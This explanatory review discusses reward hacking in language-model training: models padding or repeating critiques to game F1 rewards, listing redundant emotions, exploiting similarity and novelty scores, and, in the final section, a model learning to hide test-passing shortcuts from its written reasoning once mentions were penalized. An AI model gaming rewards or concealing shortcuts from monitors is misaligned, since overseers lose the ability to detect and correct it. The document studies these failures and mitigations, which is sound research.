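One remedy is to penalize unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from each answer's score before choosing the highest-scoring of n answers. In one example, this moved a long, wrong answer from 1st to 996th among 1,000 candidates.

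They tested the method on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

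The penalty reduced the decline on every task, although the small network had trained only on school mathematics. On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model worked best, so much of the benefit there came from relying less on a bad proxy. The penalty might not apply to copied answers, because a copied "Paris" is an ordinary short answer.

Another option is soft selection, which picks a candidate at random but favours those with higher scores, so that one overrated candidate is not chosen automatically. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this with 75 candidates on models that control robots. It helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task success under every kind of scoring error.

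Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict how a model's weights can change when it is trained on a proxy (*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). They first train the model briefly on clean examples and find the few directions in which its weights change most. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions.

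In one experiment, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters was trained on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole, and its true reward was measured on problems without one. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the true reward peaked at 0.505, but fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and 0.00 after two. With projection onto 1, 5 or 10 directions, it was between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. Two other methods of stabilizing training also ended at 0.00.

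This preliminary study covers one model and one kind of loophole, and Deng and colleagues describe the effect as a delay. The method also needs clean examples, which would have to include prompts where a copied answer is wrong in order to work against copying. A developer with enough of these examples could train on them directly.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a hard constraint can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than a penalty can. A filter that rejected any candidate identical to an example answer would solve the problem with "Paris", and accuracy on the question about Spain would then keep rising with n. But the filter would let near-copies through. It would also reject correct answers in tasks such as labelling sentiment, where the right answer is usually among the examples.

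## What happened when text similarity and other surface measures were used as rewards

When a developer includes a similarity score in the reward, premises 1 to 3 no longer matter, but it is still unclear whether training will find bad answers that score high. Several recent experiments provide evidence on this.

Most of them use a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer i gets a reward R_i. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages,

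A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, it hardly matters how far one answer outscores the others. Suppose that seven of eight answers to the question about Spain are "Madrid", which scores 0.99, and the eighth is a copied "Paris", which scores 1.00. The copy's advantage is 2.6, the same as if it led by 0.4. Like best-of-n, GRPO therefore offers little protection against an exploit that scores only slightly higher than a right answer.

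### Similarity to a reference answer

*BLEUBERI* (2025) tested a crude reward, the BLEU score between an answer and a reference answer. BLEU counts matching runs of words and penalizes answers shorter than the reference, but it does not measure meaning.

The researchers used BLEU as a reward to train models to follow general instructions. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 66.7 on creative tasks after this training, compared with 67.2 after training on a learned reward model and 60.4 after supervised training, in which a model learns to predict the reference answers token by token. Creative tasks had seemed the most likely to suffer, since they have many good answers and the reward favours only one.

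References generated entirely by language models also worked well. So did replacing BLEU with BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens by cosine similarity. Random rewards brought no meaningful gain. This control was needed because an earlier study had found that Qwen models improved at mathematics even with random rewards.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, rewarded the cosine similarity of whole texts. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. After brief supervised training on 5,000 examples, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and each answer earned

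R = 1.5 × R_sim + R_lang

R_lang is 1 if the answer keeps to one language and 0 if it mixes two. R_sim depends on s, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the reference:

- R_sim = 0 if s ≤ τ
- R_sim = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ

The threshold τ is roughly the similarity the model reached before reinforcement learning. If τ were 0.56, answers with similarities of 0.30 and 0.50 would both earn 0, and one with 0.78 would earn 0.5. Small differences between poor answers mostly add noise, and the threshold keeps them from affecting the reward.

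In translation, similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.72 and BLEU from 0.40 to 0.45. The rise in BLEU is better evidence of improvement, because training did not reward BLEU.

Supervised training on all the same data did better at translation, with a BLEU of 0.60 and a cosine similarity of 0.83. The model trained to raise cosine similarity therefore scored lower on it than a model trained to predict tokens. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, preferred the supervised model's translations in 59% of comparisons and the similarity-trained model's in 34%. The similarity-trained model kept more of its existing ability in Chinese, averaging 47.0 on a reading test compared with the supervised model's 41.8. GPT-5.2 preferred its headlines, by 51% to 35%, although they shared fewer words with the references.

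Zhang and colleagues then varied the reward for translation:

| Reward | Similarity to the reference after training |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity and language check | 0.72 |
| BLEU and language check | 0.64 |
| BLEU, cosine similarity and language check | 0.62 |
| BLEU and cosine similarity, no language check | 0.23 |

Without the language check, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking, since a multilingual embedding model may give a mixed text a high score. But similarity fell far below its starting value of 0.56 even though it was part of the reward. The model may have raised BLEU in ways that lowered similarity, or training may have broken down. The table also lacks the most useful comparison, training with cosine similarity as the only reward.

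Zhang and colleagues conclude that BLEU is a poor reward, which seems to conflict with *BLEUBERI*. However, their table measures success by similarity, which favours the similarity-based reward. Even by this measure, BLEU with the language check improved on the starting model.

### Rewards that paid for saying more

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a more ambitious use of similarity in training generative reward models. These are language models that read two answers, write a critique and choose the better one. Developers usually reward such a model for choosing the answer that people preferred, but with only two options, it can choose correctly for bad reasons. Given two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, one model described both as factually correct and chose the right one for its structure, while the human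 critic had chosen it because the other contained errors. Among correct choices, the critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and 44% of the time for one smaller model built for this task.

The researchers therefore added a reward for resembling a critique written by a person. They measured resemblance with another language model, GPT-5 mini, which picked out the points in each critique and matched them. Such matches can be scored in three ways:

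- **Recall** is the fraction of the person's points that the model also made.
- **Precision** is the fraction of the model's points that the person also made.
- **F1** combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The first reward was recall, and the model learned to write too many critiques, so its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. If a person made two points, a model that makes ten, including those two, has a recall of 1.00 but a precision of only 0.20 and an F1 of only 0.33.

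A check before training would not have revealed this weakness. The researchers had compared several measures with human labels on 49 critiques, and the most accurate, a version of recall, was right about 46. But those critiques came from models that had never been rewarded for recall, so their training had not encouraged them to pad their lists. Checking a proxy only on a reference policy's outputs can miss weaknesses that appear once a model is trained on the proxy.

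In the final design, a critique passes if its F1 on the main points is above 0.5, and the total reward is

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the model prefers the wrong answer
- 1 if it prefers the right answer but the critique does not pass
- 1 + λ if it prefers the right answer and the critique passes

where λ is between 0 and 1. This worked for a while, but in long training runs the outputs became very long, the reward for critiques rose implausibly and the reward for correct choices fell. The model had learned to repeat identical critiques.

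Repetition can raise F1 if the matching counts every copy. Suppose the person made two points and the model's critique contains one of them, along with three others. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33, so the critique fails. If the matching point appears five times instead of once, five of the critique's eight points match. Precision rises to 0.63 and F1 to 0.56, so the critique passes with no new content.

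Giving no reward for wrong choices was not enough to protect accuracy. With λ = 1, a model that chooses correctly 80% of the time and passes in a fifth of those cases averages a reward of 0.96, while a model that chooses correctly only 55% of the time but always passes in those cases averages 1.10.

Wang and colleagues responded by telling GPT-5 mini to check first whether a critique repeats itself. The similarity reward then helped modestly. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model chose the better answer 63.4% of the time with it and 61.6% without it. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but that does not match its seven scores.)

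In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered a similar problem with a reward for matching words. Their model lists the emotions of a person in a video, without being limited to a fixed set of words. Ordinary next-token training suits this task badly, because "joyful" and "awful" share letters but not meaning. The researchers instead used the task's official score as the reward. This score uses diagrams called emotion wheels to group words with related meanings before matching them with human labels.

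This reward did improve the score, but the lists of emotions became long and redundant. The score disregards synonyms, so adding them costs nothing, while each further word is another chance to match a label. To discourage this, the researchers multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the model listed more words (n) than the human labels contained (m). They compared three penalties. The second column shows what remains of the reward when the model lists eight words and there are three labels:

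| Penalty | Multiplier for 8 words and 3 labels | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 68.39 |
| log m / log n | 0.53 | 68.05 |
| m / n | 0.38 | 67.79 |
| 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.17 | 67.60 |

All three stopped the overlong lists at a cost of less than one point, though the strictest made the reward deteriorate during training. (As written, the mildest formula has a quirk. If there is only one label, log m is zero, so a list of two words earns nothing.)

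The score never fell in this case, because Lian and colleagues tested the model with the same measure they had rewarded. From the table of results alone, the model with no penalty would have looked best. They noticed the harm to readability and speed by looking at the outputs.

### Cosine similarity as a measure of novelty

A reward can also use cosine similarity to favour answers that differ from one another. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses it this way in EVOL-RL, a method that trains models on mathematics problems without an answer key. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem, and the method treats the most common final answer as correct. Training on this signal alone tends to make a model write the same kind of solution every time, which makes the right answer harder to find when the majority is wrong.

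EVOL-RL therefore adds a bonus for novelty. It embeds the reasoning in each solution and calculates

u = 1 − ½ × (average similarity + highest similarity)

The average is over solutions on the same side of the vote, and the highest is over all the solutions being compared. The method then rescales u so that, on each side, it runs from 0 for the least novel solution to 1 for the most novel. A solution earns

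- 0.5 + βu if it agrees with the majority
- −1 + βu if it disagrees
- −1 if it gives no valid answer

By default β is 0.5, so rewards range from 0.5 to 1 for majority solutions and from −1 to −0.5 for minority ones. A minority solution therefore always gets a lower reward than a majority one, however novel it is.

Zhou and colleagues varied β, which gives an unusually clear view of how the same cosine measure can help or do harm. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the 500 problems of MATH-500, without the answers, and tested it on those problems and on a harder competition, AIME 2024:

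| Strength of the novelty bonus (β) | MATH-500, one attempt | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, at least one of 16 attempts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.4% | 10.0% | 32.4% |
| 0 | 79.3% | 12.1% | 27.0% |
| 0.5 | 79.8% | 19.0% | 43.2% |
| 1.0 | 77.4% | 17.1% | 35.7% |
| 1.5 | 59.6% | 5.8% | 24.0% |
| 2.0 | 36.4% | 4.4% | 16.4% |

A moderate novelty bonus helped a lot on AIME. At β = 1.5, the most novel minority solution receives the same reward as the least novel majority one, and above that the two ranges overlap. Single-attempt accuracy then fell below its starting level, as the definition of proxy exploitation requires. The obvious explanation is that the model was producing novelty for its own sake, though the results do not show this directly.

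Zhou and colleagues also checked whether the measure detects different reasoning or only different wording. They took 60 AIME problems with 64 solutions each, and for each problem drew pairs from the most similar third and the least similar third. They then used DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model from another developer, to classify whether each pair used the same mathematical approach. Its classifications matched the cosine ranking for 83.9% of the pairs, ranging from 75.0% for the shortest solutions to 92.2% for the longest.

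Agreement would be lower if the middle third of pairs were included. The judge found different approaches in 23% of the pairs that cosine similarity rated as alike, and the same approach in 9% of those it rated as different. The second error is the one a model could exploit here, by rewording a solution to make it look new.

In a direct test of rewording, DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote 300 solutions while keeping every step. The rewrites averaged 0.83 similarity to the originals, compared with 0.68 between different solutions to the same problem. An exact copy would score 1.00, so rewording lowered similarity by 0.17, about half as much as switching to a different solution did. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that rewording barely affects the measure, but a drop of that size means a model could raise its measured novelty a fair amount through wording alone. At the bonus's default strength this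 evidently did little damage, perhaps because the bonus only ranks solutions on the same side of the vote.

### Why some of these rewards held up

The biggest difference from the worked example about capitals is that the Tibetan experiment and *BLEUBERI* compared each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt, which the model could not see while it wrote. In the worked example, the system compared each candidate with the answers to other questions, so a candidate got a perfect score by copying "Paris". With a hidden reference for each prompt, copying from the prompt, the easiest exploit for a language model, is much less useful. The only certain way to get a perfect score is to write the reference itself, which is a good answer as long as the reference is good.

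A hidden reference is better at preventing undeserved top scores than undeserved middling ones. A translation that reverses the meaning of a sentence can still score very high, as Frias's reversed instructions did, so a model would lose little reward for such an error.

Text can also score highly when its meaning is unrelated to the reference. In 2020 Congzheng Song, Alexander Rush and Vitaly Shmatikov used gradients to construct "semantic collisions", texts with unrelated meanings that a model scores as similar. Inserting one into an irrelevant document could move that document from about 1,000th place in a search ranking into the top three. Some collisions were natural enough to pass a filter that rejects improbable text. This is strong evidence for premise 5 in the models that compare texts. It is weaker evidence about training, because the attackers could use the scoring model's gradients,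 while a language model trained by GRPO has to sample an exploit before it can learn it.

The exploits that training did find were simple. The models wrote more critiques, repeated critiques or listed more emotions, and in each case the score penalized extra text too little. Recall does not penalize it at all. F1 penalizes irrelevant points but not repeated ones unless the matching removes duplicates, and the emotion score ignores synonyms. BLEU is harder to inflate in this way because it divides the number of matches by the answer's length and limits the credit for repeating a phrase.

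Successful runs may also have ended before serious problems appeared. The F1 reward helped for some time before the model learned to repeat text. The Tibetan model trained for a single pass through its data with a very low learning rate, and its final similarity of 0.72 was well below the 0.83 reached by supervised training. Its success shows that cosine similarity can guide a limited amount of training, but is little evidence of what would happen under much stronger selection.

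Adding further rewards has had mixed results. The language check helped because it covered a specific gap in the similarity score, and EVOL-RL's majority vote worked as long as novelty could not outweigh it. But when Lian and colleagues combined five rewards, including two for whether the model's reasoning matched its answer and the video, the results were worse than with the accuracy and format rewards alone. Zhang and colleagues added a reward to control length, but translations did not improve and the model lost about two points on the Chinese reading test.

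### Judges that favour length and stock praise

Open-ended writing may have no reference text to compare with, so developers often score it with a learned reward model or a language model acting as a judge. The proxy is then the model's score, which depends on features that nobody wrote down, some of which may be superficial.

Wang and colleagues looked for such features by comparing their reward model, which was trained on human criticism, with one trained only on whether it chose the right answer. The second model's critiques relied more on generic words such as "provides", "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful", and contained 1,633 different adjectives and verbs. The first model's critiques contained 4,436, and more often used words such as "incorrect", "unrelated" and "unusable". Vocabulary is itself a surface feature, so this comparison alone does not show that the second model judged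 worse.

Better evidence comes from using both models to select answers. A language model with 7 billion parameters wrote several answers to each question, and each reward model chose the best through a series of paired comparisons. The table shows how often the chosen answer was right:

| Number of answers | Programming (HumanEval+), judge trained on choices only | Programming, judge also trained on critiques | Mathematics (MATH-500), judge trained on choices only | Mathematics, judge also trained on critiques |
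|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1% | 77.1% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 77.0% | 63.7% | 64.9% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 81.0% | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 86.0% | 66.0% | 67.6% |

In programming, selection by the first judge lowered accuracy by two points, while selection by the second raised it by nine. The drop is only a few problems on a test of this size, so it may be noise, but a judge with any skill at recognizing working code should have done better with eight programs to choose from than with one. The first judge was somewhat useful in mathematics, so its weakness depended on the task.

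Language-model judges often prefer longer answers, so a model trained to score well with them may just learn to write more. Wang and colleagues checked for this by using each reward model to train a chatbot. Four other language models compared the chatbots' answers and on average preferred those from the chatbot trained with human critiques, by 52% to 39%. These answers were also shorter than the other chatbot's, so a preference for longer answers cannot explain the result.

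In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories. A judge gave each story a single score from 0 to 1 for how well it met a rubric, a list of criteria for good work. The training score climbed steadily almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained self soon levelled off at around 55% to 65%. Training therefore improved the stories somewhat, but later gains in score brought no further improvement.

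Their remedy has two parts. The judge, which is a frozen copy of the original model, compares stories in pairs. A story's reward on each criterion is the fraction of the other stories in its group that it beats:

R = (number of wins) / (G − 1)

where G is the number of stories in the group. Unless the judge can declare ties, the average reward in a group is always one half, so the scores cannot all drift up to the maximum. The rubric also changes during training. The model starts with one criterion and receives another every 100 steps. The newest always counts for half of the reward, and the older ones share the rest.

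With these changes, the model was still improving after 1,000 steps. It won 73.9% of comparisons on one writing benchmark, compared with 57.5% for the model trained on a fixed rubric. People preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On another benchmark, the two trained models scored almost the same (80.9 and 80.3), and the original scored 77.0.

Pairwise comparison does not remove a judge's bias toward surface features. If the judge prefers longer stories, the longest one will win most of its pairs, and the model will learn to write longer stories. Changing the criteria probably helps more, because the model has less time to learn to exploit any one of them. Motwani and colleagues also rely on GPT-5.2 for much of their evaluation, so the human comparison is important independent evidence.

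Another option is to keep updating the model that predicts the reward. Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues trained a separate model to predict the critique reward where no human critique was available. This model became less accurate as the style of the critiques changed during training, but it stayed accurate if they kept retraining it on new critiques that they could compare with human ones.

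### A penalty on what a model writes in its reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes they write that they are about to take a shortcut, such as passing a test without solving the problem. These statements are a useful warning to developers, but they are also a surface feature of the text, since a model can take a shortcut without mentioning it.

In October 2026, Google released its Gemini 4 Argon model and described what happened when a small training run, not part of any production model, penalized these statements. The description is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts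 that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, unmentioned shortcuts became roughly four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2), while openly mentioned ones fell by only about 10% (1.26 × 63.6 / 88.8). A developer who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

The penalty may not have caused the increase in shortcuts, because models often find more of them as reinforcement learning continues. There is better evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, since mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training signal no longer depended on the written reasoning. But this compares two small runs, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model.

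The penalty failed in the same way as the similarity rewards. The developers wanted fewer shortcuts, but the penalty was triggered by words about shortcuts, and changing the words was easier than changing the behaviour. The consequences are worse here because those words also let people detect the shortcuts.
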